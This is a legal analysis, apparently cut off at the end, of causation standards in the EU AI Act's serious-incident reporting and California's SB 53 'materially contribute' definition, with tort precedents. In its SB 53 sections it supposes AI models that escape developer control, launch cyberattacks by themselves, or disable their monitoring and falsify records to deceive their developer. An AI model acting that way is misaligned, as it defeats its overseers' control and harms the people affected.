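# When an AI harm must be reported: the EU's "directly or indirectly" standard and the US "material contribution" standard

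## Reporting duties, testing duties and the legal tests of causation

Incident-reporting laws for artificial intelligence (AI) require companies to tell a public authority when one of their systems plays a part in serious harm. Airlines and drug makers have had similar duties for decades, but these duties are new to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four listed kinds of harm. California, New York and Illinois have written laws for frontier developers, the companies that train models above a set amount of computation. These laws use the standard of whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass casualties or very large property damage. Both phrases are causal standards, which set how closely an AI must be connected to a harm for the law to apply.

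Suppose a man with middling programming skills tries to extort money from a hospital. A chatbot explains a known flaw in the hospital's software and fixes the code he wrote to exploit it. He uses the code to lock the hospital's computers, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies on the longer drive. Must the chatbot's maker tell a regulator? One reason to say yes is that the chatbot fixed the code he ran on the hospital's machines. It is also easy to argue for no, because the man chose to attack, the hospital had left the flaw open, and he might have succeeded using a search engine instead.

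Apart from causation, these laws require harm of a certain kind and size, called the harm threshold. A law that required mass casualties would not cover the hospital attack, which killed one person, even if the chatbot had written all the code and picked the target. A blackout costing billions would meet nearly any threshold, but the AI's contribution could still be too small to satisfy the causation test.

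Reporting and testing duties also apply at different times. A reporting duty begins after something has gone wrong, and the developer traces the steps that led to it. Testing is required before release, when there is no harm to trace, so the developer has to estimate how much the model would increase the probability of one.

A duty to report a harm is different from liability for it. Liability means that somebody must pay for the harm or face punishment, while a report only gives information to a regulator, and a developer may have to report an event that no court would ever blame on it. Much of what lawyers know about words like "cause" and "contribute" comes from tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. They will apply that knowledge to the new AI statutes, but it fits them imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats the legal meaning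 of causation as depending partly on a rule's purpose, and liability rules and reporting rules have different purposes. A mistaken finding of liability can cost a company millions, while a needless report takes some staff time. The process also differs. In court, the injured person has to prove that causation is more likely than not, whereas a developer has a few days to decide whether to report, based on whatever its logs contain and with no opposing party.

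### Four tests from the law of torts

Under the but-for test, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. If a cook leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove and the kitchen burns, the cook caused the fire, because it would not have happened if the cook had turned off the stove. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, the latest in a line of summaries of the common law that American judges often follow, makes this the ordinary test. One harm can have many but-for causes. A landlord who never fitted a smoke alarm may be another cause of the same fire, and under the Institute's commentary, other causes, innocent or wrongful, do not displace the one at issue. So the criminal's choice and the hospital's neglect do not rule out the chatbot as a cause under this test, but evidence that the man would have succeeded without it would.

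American courts adopted the substantial factor test partly because the but-for test sometimes gives odd results. If three people push a parked car into a pond when any two would have been enough, the car would have ended up in the water even if one of them had not pushed. None of them is therefore a but-for cause, though they plainly did it. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and requires it to be more than remote or trivial. Support for the test has weakened in other states. Garmisa (2021) recounts that the Restatements of 1939 and 1965 included it, the third Restatement dropped it, and the highest court of Massachusetts then went back to the but-for test in most cases.

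California's leading case, *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), shows how small a contribution can count as a cause. Charles Rutherford worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard where he breathed asbestos dust, smoked about a pack a day for 30 years or more, and died of lung cancer in 1988. His family sued the makers of the asbestos products, nearly all of whom settled before the trial on fault, leaving Owens-Illinois. Nobody could say which fiber had started the tumor, or whose product it came from. The California Supreme Court held that it was enough for the family to show, to a reasonable medical probability, that exposure to the company's product had been a substantial factor in his risk of cancer, and that a contribution qualifies if it is "more than negligible or theoretical". Owens-Illinois lost even though the jury had put its share of the fault at 1.2%.

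However, the court framed its rule about risk for asbestos-related cancer. In ordinary cases, a Californian judge may add a sentence to the standard instruction saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. This addition makes the test largely a but-for test. The Judicial Council tells judges to leave the sentence out where independent causes operate at the same time and each would have been enough to cause the harm.

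Material contribution is the British and Australian counterpart of the substantial factor test, and its wording is very close to that of the American AI statutes. If two taps run into a bath until it overflows, whoever opened the smaller tap has materially contributed to the flood, provided its flow was more than a trickle. The phrase is best known from *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. John Wardlaw breathed silica dust for eight years at a foundry in Leith and contracted pneumoconiosis, a lung disease. Most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for that part because nobody then knew how to contain it. The rest came mainly from swing grinders, whose extraction pipes the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations.

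A dissenting judge in the court below had asked which source was the more probable cause of the disease and concluded that it was the hammers. Lord Reid thought this was the wrong question. Because the disease came from all the dust together, he asked whether the grinders had added a material amount, meaning any amount too large to dismiss as trivial. The employer lost, and sixty years later, in *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), the Privy Council attributed the result to the grinder dust being a partial cause of the entire injury rather than a cause of only part of it.

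Lawyers still dispute whether a material contribution has to be necessary for the harm. Foster (2023), in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for'*, argues that in a sense it does. Wardlaw would not have fallen ill without the set of causes made up of the hammers and grinders, and the grinders were a non-trivial part of that set. The Privy Council also regarded the case as an orthodox application of the but-for test. Foster quotes an opposing view from Justice Edelman of the High Court of Australia, who holds that a defendant can, exceptionally, be responsible for contributing to a loss that would have occurred anyway. Foster's reading depends on the point that without the guilty dust the harm would not have occurred "as it did". Nearly every detail changes how a harm occurs, so almost any contribution could count as necessary on that wording. If a contribution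 must be necessary, an AI model would not "materially contribute" to a harm that the attacker would have caused without it.

Remoteness limits exclude some causes that have already passed a factual test. Suppose a garage returns a car a day late, so its owner takes the bus and is injured when a truck hits it. The owner would not have been injured but for the delay, yet no court would make the garage pay the medical bills. The Judicial Council's notes quote a ruling that the causes of an event may go "back to the dawn of humanity", so judges set a limit, partly on policy grounds. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and it has no precise definition. The Stanford entry lists the usual phrases (direct, foreseeable, not freakish, not a coincidence) and notes that they don't all mean the same thing in decided cases.

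The most important of these limits for AI misuse is that, at common law, a later human act can break the chain of causation if it is voluntary, independent and gravely culpable, which usually means intentional. The hospital attacker fits that description well. In a damages suit, the chatbot's maker would argue that its connection to the patient's death ended when the attacker decided to act. That defense may fail because, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor. The passage of time alone is a weaker defense. A California appeal court has warned that the word "remote" could mislead jurors in asbestos cases, where the disease appears many years after exposure.

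### A rise from 5% to 6%

Numbers make the gap between the tests easier to see. Of every 100 people who try a certain kind of attack without AI, say, 5 succeed. With a particular model's help, 6 do. Someone who used the model now carries out a successful attack. Did the model make the difference? Five of the six successes would have happened anyway, so the chance that this one is the extra success is 1 in 6. Writing *p*₀ for the risk without the AI and *p*₁ for the risk with it:

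probability that the AI made the difference = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (6 − 5) / 6 ≈ 17%

A court that required proof that but-for causation was more likely than not would reject the claim. The fraction exceeds one half only if *p*₁ is more than twice *p*₀, so from a base of 5% the model would have to raise the success rate above 10%. From a base of 0.5%, however, the same rise of one percentage point gives a fraction of 67%, which meets the test.

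Courts are familiar with this arithmetic from cases about drugs and chemicals. According to the American Law Institute's commentary on toxic substances, which Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* reproduces, if exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease in a group, then it probably caused the disease in any one exposed patient. This holds only if the causal effect is genuine, the measure of the risk is reasonably reliable, and the patient is comparable to the people in the study.

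All of these are unreliable for AI. People who turn to a model may be less skilled or more determined than those who do not, and researchers cannot separate the model's effect from these differences unless they assign the model at random. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 5 and 6 successes could easily arise by chance, and a trial would need roughly 8,000 people per group to detect that difference in rates reliably. Laboratory volunteers also differ from criminals, who may have months to work.

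The arithmetic also assumes that the model never causes an attacker to fail. Suppose its bad advice causes three attackers to fail who would have succeeded alone, while its good advice enables four others to succeed who would have failed alone. There are still 5 successes without the model and 6 with it, but four of those six, or 67%, now depend on the model. Strictly, 17% is therefore a minimum. The formula also doesn't account for a model that makes an attack come sooner or do more damage, because it counts only whether each harm happens.

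For such reasons, the Institute's commentary warns against turning the doubling rule into a fixed requirement. Evidence about the individual case can raise or lower the figure. This might be evidence that rules out other known causes of a disease or, when an AI is involved, the chat log. If the man's code had failed for three weeks and began to work an hour after the model fixed it, 17% is no longer a sensible estimate for him.

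A contribution test can give a different result on the original numbers. The mended code was used in the attack, much as the grinder dust was part of what Wardlaw inhaled. If the code contributed meaningfully, a court following Lord Reid could call its contribution material without deciding what the man would have done alone. The California court's rule for asbestos, if extended to software, would support the same result, since a rise from 5% to 6% increases the risk by a fifth, which is hard to describe as negligible or theoretical. This result is far from guaranteed, because a judge who thinks a contribution must also be necessary would return to the 17% chance that the code made the difference.

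The 17% matters little for a testing duty, because nobody needs to trace a particular harm to the model before release. The developer can instead take the difference in success rates, one extra success per hundred attempts, and multiply it by the number of likely attempts and the damage each success would do. The forecast harm from a model can therefore be alarming even if the model fails a but-for test in every case that follows.

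### When either cause would have been enough

If two people set separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, neither person caused the loss under the but-for test, because the house would have burned down anyway. Almost nobody accepts that result. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law institute at Harvard, describes a case known as *Anderson* as the classic authority for holding each person liable. The third Restatement likewise treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. Sebok (2024) reads this provision as also covering the harder case in which one cause is wrongful and the other is innocent, such as lightning.

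The same problem would arise with software instead of fires if the attacker got a working program from each of two rival chatbots and ran both against the hospital at the same moment. Each company could truthfully say that the computers would have locked without its product. Neither would have anything to report under a but-for standard, but both would under a contribution standard that follows *Anderson*.

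The analysis changes if only one program ran. Suppose the man used the chatbot's version, but an equally good one was available on a public forum. The unused copy caused nothing, and according to the Stanford entry, the law assigns responsibility to the cause that actually operated. Yet a strict but-for test would not count the chatbot as a cause, because the man could have used the forum's copy instead. In another kind of case, one of two sources did the damage and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case that the California court discusses at length in *Rutherford*, two hunters fired carelessly and a single pellet hit the plaintiff's eye. There was a 50% chance that the pellet came from either hunter, which is not enough for proof, so the court required each of them to show that it was not his. In *Rutherford*, the court declined to shift the burden of proof in this way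 for asbestos, where there were many possible culprits and the products differed in toxicity.

### Length and weight

"Indirect" describes the length of a causal chain, measured by the number of steps and of other people's decisions between the AI and the harm, while "material" describes how much the AI's part mattered. A chatbot that corrects the spelling of a ransom note is one step from the crime but adds almost nothing to it. A model that invents a new attack program, which passes through three sellers before somebody uses it a year later, is many steps from the harm but may have been indispensable to it. The distinction is imperfect because the law sometimes treats a cause as weakening with distance.

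The verb in a causation standard also matters. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a drug dealer faced a 20-year minimum sentence under a statute that applied if death "results from" the use of a drug. The heroin he sold had contributed to a user's death, but the prosecution had not shown that the man would have lived without it. The justices unanimously ruled for the dealer, holding that the statute required but-for causation, at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself. According to Courthouse News, Justice Scalia contrasted the words Congress enacted with a mix of factors to which drug use "merely contributed". Some states had used "contributes to" in their statutes.

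Neither standard is simply wider than the other. The AI Act's verb, "leads to", is closer to "results from" than to "contributes", though the American drug case does not bind anyone in Europe. If a European authority read "leads to" as requiring but-for causation, the Act would not cover the model that raised the risk from 5% to 6%, regardless of how many intermediate steps "indirectly" allowed, but "materially contribute" might still cover it. The EU standard more clearly covers the program that passed through three sellers, because "indirectly" includes such a chain on its face. "Materially contribute" does not address the length of the chain, and a developer could argue that the intervening crimes broke the causal connection.

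## 2017 to 2024: How "directly or indirectly" came into the EU AI Act

Medical device law used the words "directly or indirectly" long before the AI Act did, probably because of laboratory tests. A pacemaker that stops harms the patient directly, but a wrong blood test result does harm only through the treatment decisions based on it. For example, if a test wrongly shows that an infection has cleared, a doctor may stop the antibiotics too soon. If the law covered only direct harm, the test's maker could argue that it had nothing to report because the doctor's decision caused the harm.

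The European Union's *Directive 98/79/EC* (1998), on tests of samples from the body, made that argument hard to sustain. Its reporting article covered any malfunction that, "directly or indirectly, might lead to or might have led to" a death or a serious deterioration in health. A 1993 directive on ordinary medical devices used nearly the same sentence without "directly or indirectly", which suggests the drafters added those words with tests in mind. The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), then applied them to medical devices in general. Article 2(65) defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" a death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat.

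The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of officials from the member states, explained the term in *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023). Indirect harm can follow when somebody makes a medical decision, acts or fails to act because of information from a device. The examples include a misdiagnosis, a delayed treatment and a transfusion of the wrong material. A November 2024 revision, which Casus Consulting (2024) reproduces, adds the example of a blood pressure monitor whose inaccurate readings lead the user to give the wrong dose of a drug, which makes the patient seriously ill.

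In all these examples, the person whose actions linked the device to the harm trusted the device and used it for its proper purpose. The man who attacked the hospital with a chatbot's help did neither, so device law is a weak precedent for treating deliberate misuse as an indirect cause of harm. The guidance does list a cyberattack on life-supporting devices as a serious public health threat, but in that example the device is the target of the attack rather than a tool for carrying it out, as the chatbot was.

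The guidance is more useful on how strong the link must be. A manufacturer has to report if it cannot reasonably exclude its device as "a contributory cause", and where several devices and drugs are involved, it should assume that its own may have contributed. If it is still in doubt, it must report. This is much closer to a contribution test than to a but-for test. A European authority that applied the same approach to AI would read "leads to" more broadly than the English words suggest. It would not have to, since the guidance is not binding even in device law.

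### What changed between 2021 and 2024

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, used the device formula in its first version of the AI Act. Article 3(44) of the Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead to" death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The words "might have led" extended the definition to near misses, events that could have caused such harm but did not.

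Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue. A dispatcher notices, sends an ambulance at once, and the patient recovers. Under the 2021 wording, the provider would have had to report the error because it might have led to a death. Device law would also require a report. Under its guidance, manufacturers should consider what might have happened in less fortunate circumstances, for instance if nobody had stepped in.

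The final Act uses only "leads to", so the dispatcher's good catch is no longer a serious incident. The deletion came during negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's first compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), changed several definitions in November 2021. The two institutions reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. Digital Policy Alert dates Parliament's vote to March 13, 2024 and the Council's adoption to May 21.

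The practical case for the deletion is that authorities could have received more reports than they could handle, since nearly any error in software that sorts job applications or loan requests might lead to a breach of somebody's rights. But the software fault behind the error that the dispatcher caught could cause the same error on a busier night, when nobody catches it. Under the final wording, the duty to report an incident arises only after the fault has hurt somebody. Article 20 of the Act is a partial substitute. It requires a provider to inform the authorities when it learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty applies only if the provider concludes that the system is dangerous, and a single averted accident may not convince it.

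Medical devices that contain high-risk AI are an exception. Under Article 73(10), which DATUREX reproduces, their makers send AI Act reports only about breaches of fundamental rights. They report physical harm under device law, which still covers near misses. An AI error that almost causes a death can therefore be reportable if the system misread a scan but not if it misranked an emergency call.

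The negotiators also moved fundamental rights into the definition. The 2021 definition did not mention them, although Article 62 of the proposal separately required providers to report a malfunction that "constitutes a breach" of the laws protecting them. The final definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to such a breach, which seems to merge the two duties. Under the old wording, the provider of recruitment software that marks women down could have argued that the software only produced scores and that the recruiter who rejected the women committed the breach. That argument is weaker under the new wording, because the scores led to the rejections.

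### Article 3(49), word by word

The final definition, which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, requires "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms.

The Act does not define *incident*. Device law does, with a list that includes malfunctions, errors caused by confusing design, poor instructions and side effects. *Malfunctioning* implies that a system failed to work as intended. If *incident* adds anything to that, it presumably covers some events in which the system worked as intended but harm followed. The chatbot that fixed the hospital attacker's code did what a coding assistant is meant to do. The Act's definition of *serious incident* does not settle whether his attack counts as an incident of that system or only as a crime by someone who used it.

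Article 3(1) defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Most of these outputs can hurt someone only after a person or another machine acts on them. A credit score, for example, harms an applicant when a bank relies on it to refuse a loan. Laboratory tests can cause harm in the same way, which is a good reason for borrowing the wording of the medical device rules. Without *indirectly*, the Act's definition of a serious incident would miss much of the harm that high-risk uses can cause.

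*Directly or indirectly* sets no limit on the number of steps, the time that passes or the number of people involved. The Commission did not interpret the phrase until 2025, after the Act had become law. *Leads to* requires that the harm has happened. The Act does not qualify it with an adverb such as "materially" or "mainly", or require that the provider could have foreseen the result. It also does not specify whether the but-for test applies.

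The word "serious" applies to some of the four harms and not to others:

- *Health:* the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health.
- *Infrastructure:* a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible.
- *Rights:* an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, with no adjective at all.
- *Property and environment:* serious harm to either.

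The definition contains no minimum casualty count or sum of money. One death is enough, so the death of the patient on the longer ambulance ride meets the harm threshold. Read literally, one job rejection also meets it if the rejection infringes a law that protects fundamental rights. The infrastructure threshold is oddly high by comparison, because the disruption must be irreversible. Engineers can usually restore a power grid within days, and a provider could argue that a repaired disruption was never irreversible, however much it cost. The provider would still have to report the blackout if it killed somebody or seriously damaged property.

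### The OECD's parallel definitions

In May 2024, the month the Council adopted the Act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its own definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The paper, as quoted by beSpacific, defines an "AI incident" as an event, or a series of them, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

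The definition of a "serious AI incident" uses the same causal wording but requires more severe harm: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. This is nearly identical to Article 3(49). EU negotiators reached agreement five months before the OECD published its paper, so they cannot have copied the finished paper, though the two groups worked on the subject over the same period.

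The OECD definition covers "use", so the hospital attack is clearly a serious AI incident under it, whether or not the chatbot malfunctioned. The EU definition covers the attack only if "incident" is read broadly enough. The Act is stricter on rights, because it requires only an infringement, while the OECD definition requires a serious violation.

The OECD also covers near misses. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU legislators removed possible harms from their definition without creating a separate category for them. The OECD's terms have no legal force, although the European Commission says it wants its approach to reporting to fit with the OECD's.

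### Article 73: deadlines and the trigger

Article 73, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any incident that meets the definition of "serious incident". They must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. That authority must then notify the Commission immediately.

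The AI Act's reporting deadlines also follow medical device law. The 2021 proposal had a single limit of 15 days, and the final text adds two shorter limits for the most serious cases, much as the Medical Device Regulation does.

| Latest date for the report | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious public health threat | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states (a "widespread infringement") |
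| 10 days | Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Death |
| 15 days | Any other serious incident | Any other serious incident |

These are maximum periods, counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. Suppose the maker of the emergency-call system learns on March 1 that a caller has died after a low ranking. If its engineers suspect the ranking on March 4, the report is due at once. If they are still investigating on March 11, the maker can send an incomplete report and finish it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into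 the cause.

"Reasonable likelihood" sounds more demanding than the device rule, which requires only that a causal link be "reasonably possible". The difference would matter for the AI model that raised an attack's success rate from 5% to 6%, if it were part of a high-risk system. The chance that the model made the difference in any one successful attack was at least 17%. With that figure, a device manufacturer could hardly rule out its product as a contributory cause. An AI provider could argue that 17% is only a possibility, not a likelihood, and Article 73 doesn't require providers to report when in doubt, as the device rules require of manufacturers.

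The Act is also unclear about whether a provider must report by the fifteenth day if it still does not know whether its AI led to the harm. The 15-day limit applies "in any event", which suggests that it must. But an event is a serious incident only if the AI led to the harm, so the provider can argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident and that the 15 days have not started. If that argument succeeded, providers that investigated more slowly would have longer to report.

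Logs are the obvious evidence for tracing the cause of an incident. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of incident reporting to August 2, 2026, but lists the duty to keep logs under December 2, 2027, 16 months later.

### Article 55(1)(c): a duty on models, a definition about systems

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so Article 73 would not apply to the maker of the chatbot in the hospital attack, but Article 55(1)(c) might. It covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general models. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.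 They must report "without undue delay", and only the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an event involving an AI *system*, but Article 55 places the duty to report on the provider of a *model*. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, distinguish the two by describing a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

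This hardly matters for a company that runs a chatbot on its own model, because it provides both the model and the system. It matters more when a small firm builds a debt-collection tool on another company's model and the tool drives a borrower to suicide. The incident belongs to the small firm's system. The model's provider may never have seen the conversation, and the firm may have caused the harm with its own instructions to the model. On a narrow reading, the provider must report only when the model itself was at fault. A broader reading is at least as natural, because the provider must report "relevant information about serious incidents", and those words do not limit the incidents to its own systems.

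Recital 115 partly supports the broader reading. It refers to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which implies that incidents can start with models, and "use" includes what other firms build with them. But it also adds a link to the causal chain, because the model must cause the incident and the incident must then lead, directly or indirectly, to the harm. "Indirectly" applies only to the second link, while the wording for the first is simply "causes". A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the article lacks.

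The Act's concept of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects, whereas a serious incident requires actual harm. If a model escaped its developer's control but was stopped before it caused any of the four harms, the escape would be an alarming sign of systemic risk but not a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) warns that future AI break-ins may not have to be reported, even though the one in July 2026 did.

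The Commission's 2025 draft guidance deals with Article 73 and expressly leaves out the duty on model providers, so it does not resolve any of this. Some harms fall under neither article. If the hospital attacker had used a chatbot that was outside the list of high-risk uses and built on a model below the systemic-risk category, no provider would have had to report the patient's death, even though it would have met the definition's harm threshold.

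## 2024 to 2026: How US states came to require a material contribution

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was Senate Bill 1047 of 2024. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could "cause or materially enable" critical harms, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that replaced it. To enable something usually means to make it possible, so a developer could have argued that its model did not enable a harm the attacker could have caused without it. That reading would have brought the phrase close to a but-for test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill before anyone had to settle the question. He objected mainly that it singled out large, expensive models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

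Newsom signed the replacement, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It uses "materially contribute" instead. Between the two bills, a working group commissioned by Newsom advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk AI adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee presents SB 53's central definition as a response to that advice. "Contribute" sounds looser than "enable", which would broaden the phrase's meaning, but the legislators' aim of covering only added risk would narrow it.

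### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

The central definition is that of "catastrophic risk". In the text that a library of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers any foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

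- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a small group tries for months to make a nerve agent and keeps failing at one step. A frontier model gives expert-level advice on that step, and the group releases the agent in a train station, killing 60 people. The case meets the harm threshold, and the model's conduct is on the list. The remaining question is whether deploying the model materially contributed to the deaths.

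The hospital attack would fall outside the definition even if it had killed 60 people. The man chose the target and ran the code himself, so the chatbot did not act without human oversight, and its maker would not have to consider whether it materially contributed to the harm. The single-incident rule excludes other large harms, such as a hundred unconnected AI frauds that cost $20 million each. Together they cost $2 billion, but no single fraud reaches $1 billion.

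The definition covers what the developer's activity contributed, including its storage of the model, and not only what the model's answers contributed. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and use the copy to attack someone. The developer has neither used the model nor deployed it for the thieves, but its careless storage may still have contributed to the harm.

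The word "foreseeable" further narrows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It excludes disasters that nobody could have foreseen, however much the model contributed to them. The EU's definition of a serious incident has no such limit.

SB 53 also lists three exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government, and the other two concern causation. Under one of these, a risk does not count if it comes from information in the model's output that is "otherwise publicly accessible" in a substantially similar form. This works like a but-for test for one type of help, information, except that the output is always compared with what is publicly accessible. If a textbook explains the step that the nerve agent group could not work out, the exclusion applies even if the group would never have found the book.

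The alternative source must be something other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. If only a rival chatbot could have given the same answer, the exclusion does not apply. If two companies' chatbots gave the group identical advice, neither company could excuse itself by citing the other's chatbot, as it might under a but-for test.

How similar the form must be is open to argument. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which can direct someone to facts about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that combines such facts and guides the user through making a pathogen. If the group's answer existed only in fragments across a dozen papers, and the model put them together and found the group's particular mistake, its output was arguably not in a similar form to anything public. The exclusion also covers only information, so the developer of a model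 that attacks a power company by itself could not rely on it.

The remaining exclusion uses the causal phrase a second time. It covers harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, a criminal program might use a frontier model to translate its menus while a separate hacking tool does the damage. The wording is odd because it implies that a model can be one cause of a harm without materially contributing to it. The exclusion also looks redundant, since such a harm would probably fall outside the main definition anyway. It may be meant to reassure developers whose models other companies build into larger products.

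### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event, each with its own causal words:

- *Weights:* unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized copying or modification of them, that "results in" death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophe:* harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
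- *Loss of control:* loss of control of a frontier model "causing" death or bodily injury.
- *Deception:* a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The phrase "materially contribute" appears in none of the four categories. It affects reporting only through the definition of catastrophic risk, which the catastrophe and deception categories rely on. The weights and loss-of-control categories use ordinary causal verbs and have a much lower harm threshold. If a model escaped its developer's control and switched off a single patient's ventilator, the developer would have to report the death, and neither the 50-victim threshold nor the material contribution test would apply.

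"Results in" closely resembles "results from", which the U.S. Supreme Court read as requiring but-for causation in the case of the heroin dealer. A California court need not follow that decision when interpreting state law, and might apply the state's substantial factor test instead. If it did follow the decision, SB 53 would require a stronger causal link for one death after a theft of model weights than for a mass-casualty attack.

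The catastrophe category is hard to apply because it can be read in two ways. On the natural reading, a risk of mass casualties materializes when mass casualties occur, so the developer reports only if the harm exceeds one of the two thresholds. On a wider reading, a smaller harm could also count. Suppose a model acting alone launches a cyberattack that could foreseeably have caused over $1 billion in damage, but engineers stop it after $3 million. That damage could be described as harm from a catastrophic risk that partly materialized. The natural reading seems better, because the drafters wrote "bodily injury" into the neighboring categories when they wanted a lower threshold.

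Only the deception category requires no harm. Suppose a model doing research inside the company that developed it disables its monitoring program and falsifies the record. If this shows that the model has become materially more likely to contribute to a catastrophe, the company must report it even if nobody was harmed. The company would not have to report a model that deceived only a customer, because the category covers deception of the developer.

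### The late amendments

Legislators narrowed SB 53's reporting duty shortly before the bill passed. The committee's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025 lists changes made to answer opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". The latest amendments had been in print only since the week before, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. EU negotiators had similarly removed "might have led" from the AI Act, though California's deception category still covers some events without victims.

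Under the final text, a developer that discovers a theft of its weights need not report it until somebody is injured as a result, unless the theft leads to a catastrophe in some other way. The committee's analysis gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an event that would require immediate notice to law enforcement. That example no longer seems to hold after the amendments, because the duty to give urgent notice applies only to a critical safety incident, and a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone is not one unless the model also deceived its developer. So if a developer found the nerve agent group's chats before the release, SB 53 would not require it to tell anybody.

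The act's whistleblower rules contain a second copy of the definitions, which still covers a theft of weights that damages only property. Companies report under the first copy, so this does not widen their duty. The broader wording may be left over from an earlier draft.

### What "materially contribute" could mean

SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, and at least four readings are plausible. The nerve agent attack helps show how they differ, if we again assume that 5 of every 100 groups like this one would succeed without the model and 6 would succeed with it.

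The phrase may mean playing a more than trivial part, as it did in Wardlaw's case about foundry dust. On that reading, the developer would have to report because the model's advice went into making the agent, and would not have to decide whether the group would have succeeded anyway. SB 53's text supports this reading. It uses "results in" and "causing" elsewhere, and a change of verb normally signals a change of meaning. It also tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings include the need to inform authorities promptly of emerging risks.

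The whistleblower rules give some further support for the view that a factor can contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it. An employee who alleges retaliation must show that forbidden conduct was "a contributing factor" in the punishment. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. If a contributing factor had to be necessary, the employee's case would already rule out that defense. This is only modest evidence, because the test is standard in employment law and the drafters may not have been thinking of AI when they copied it.

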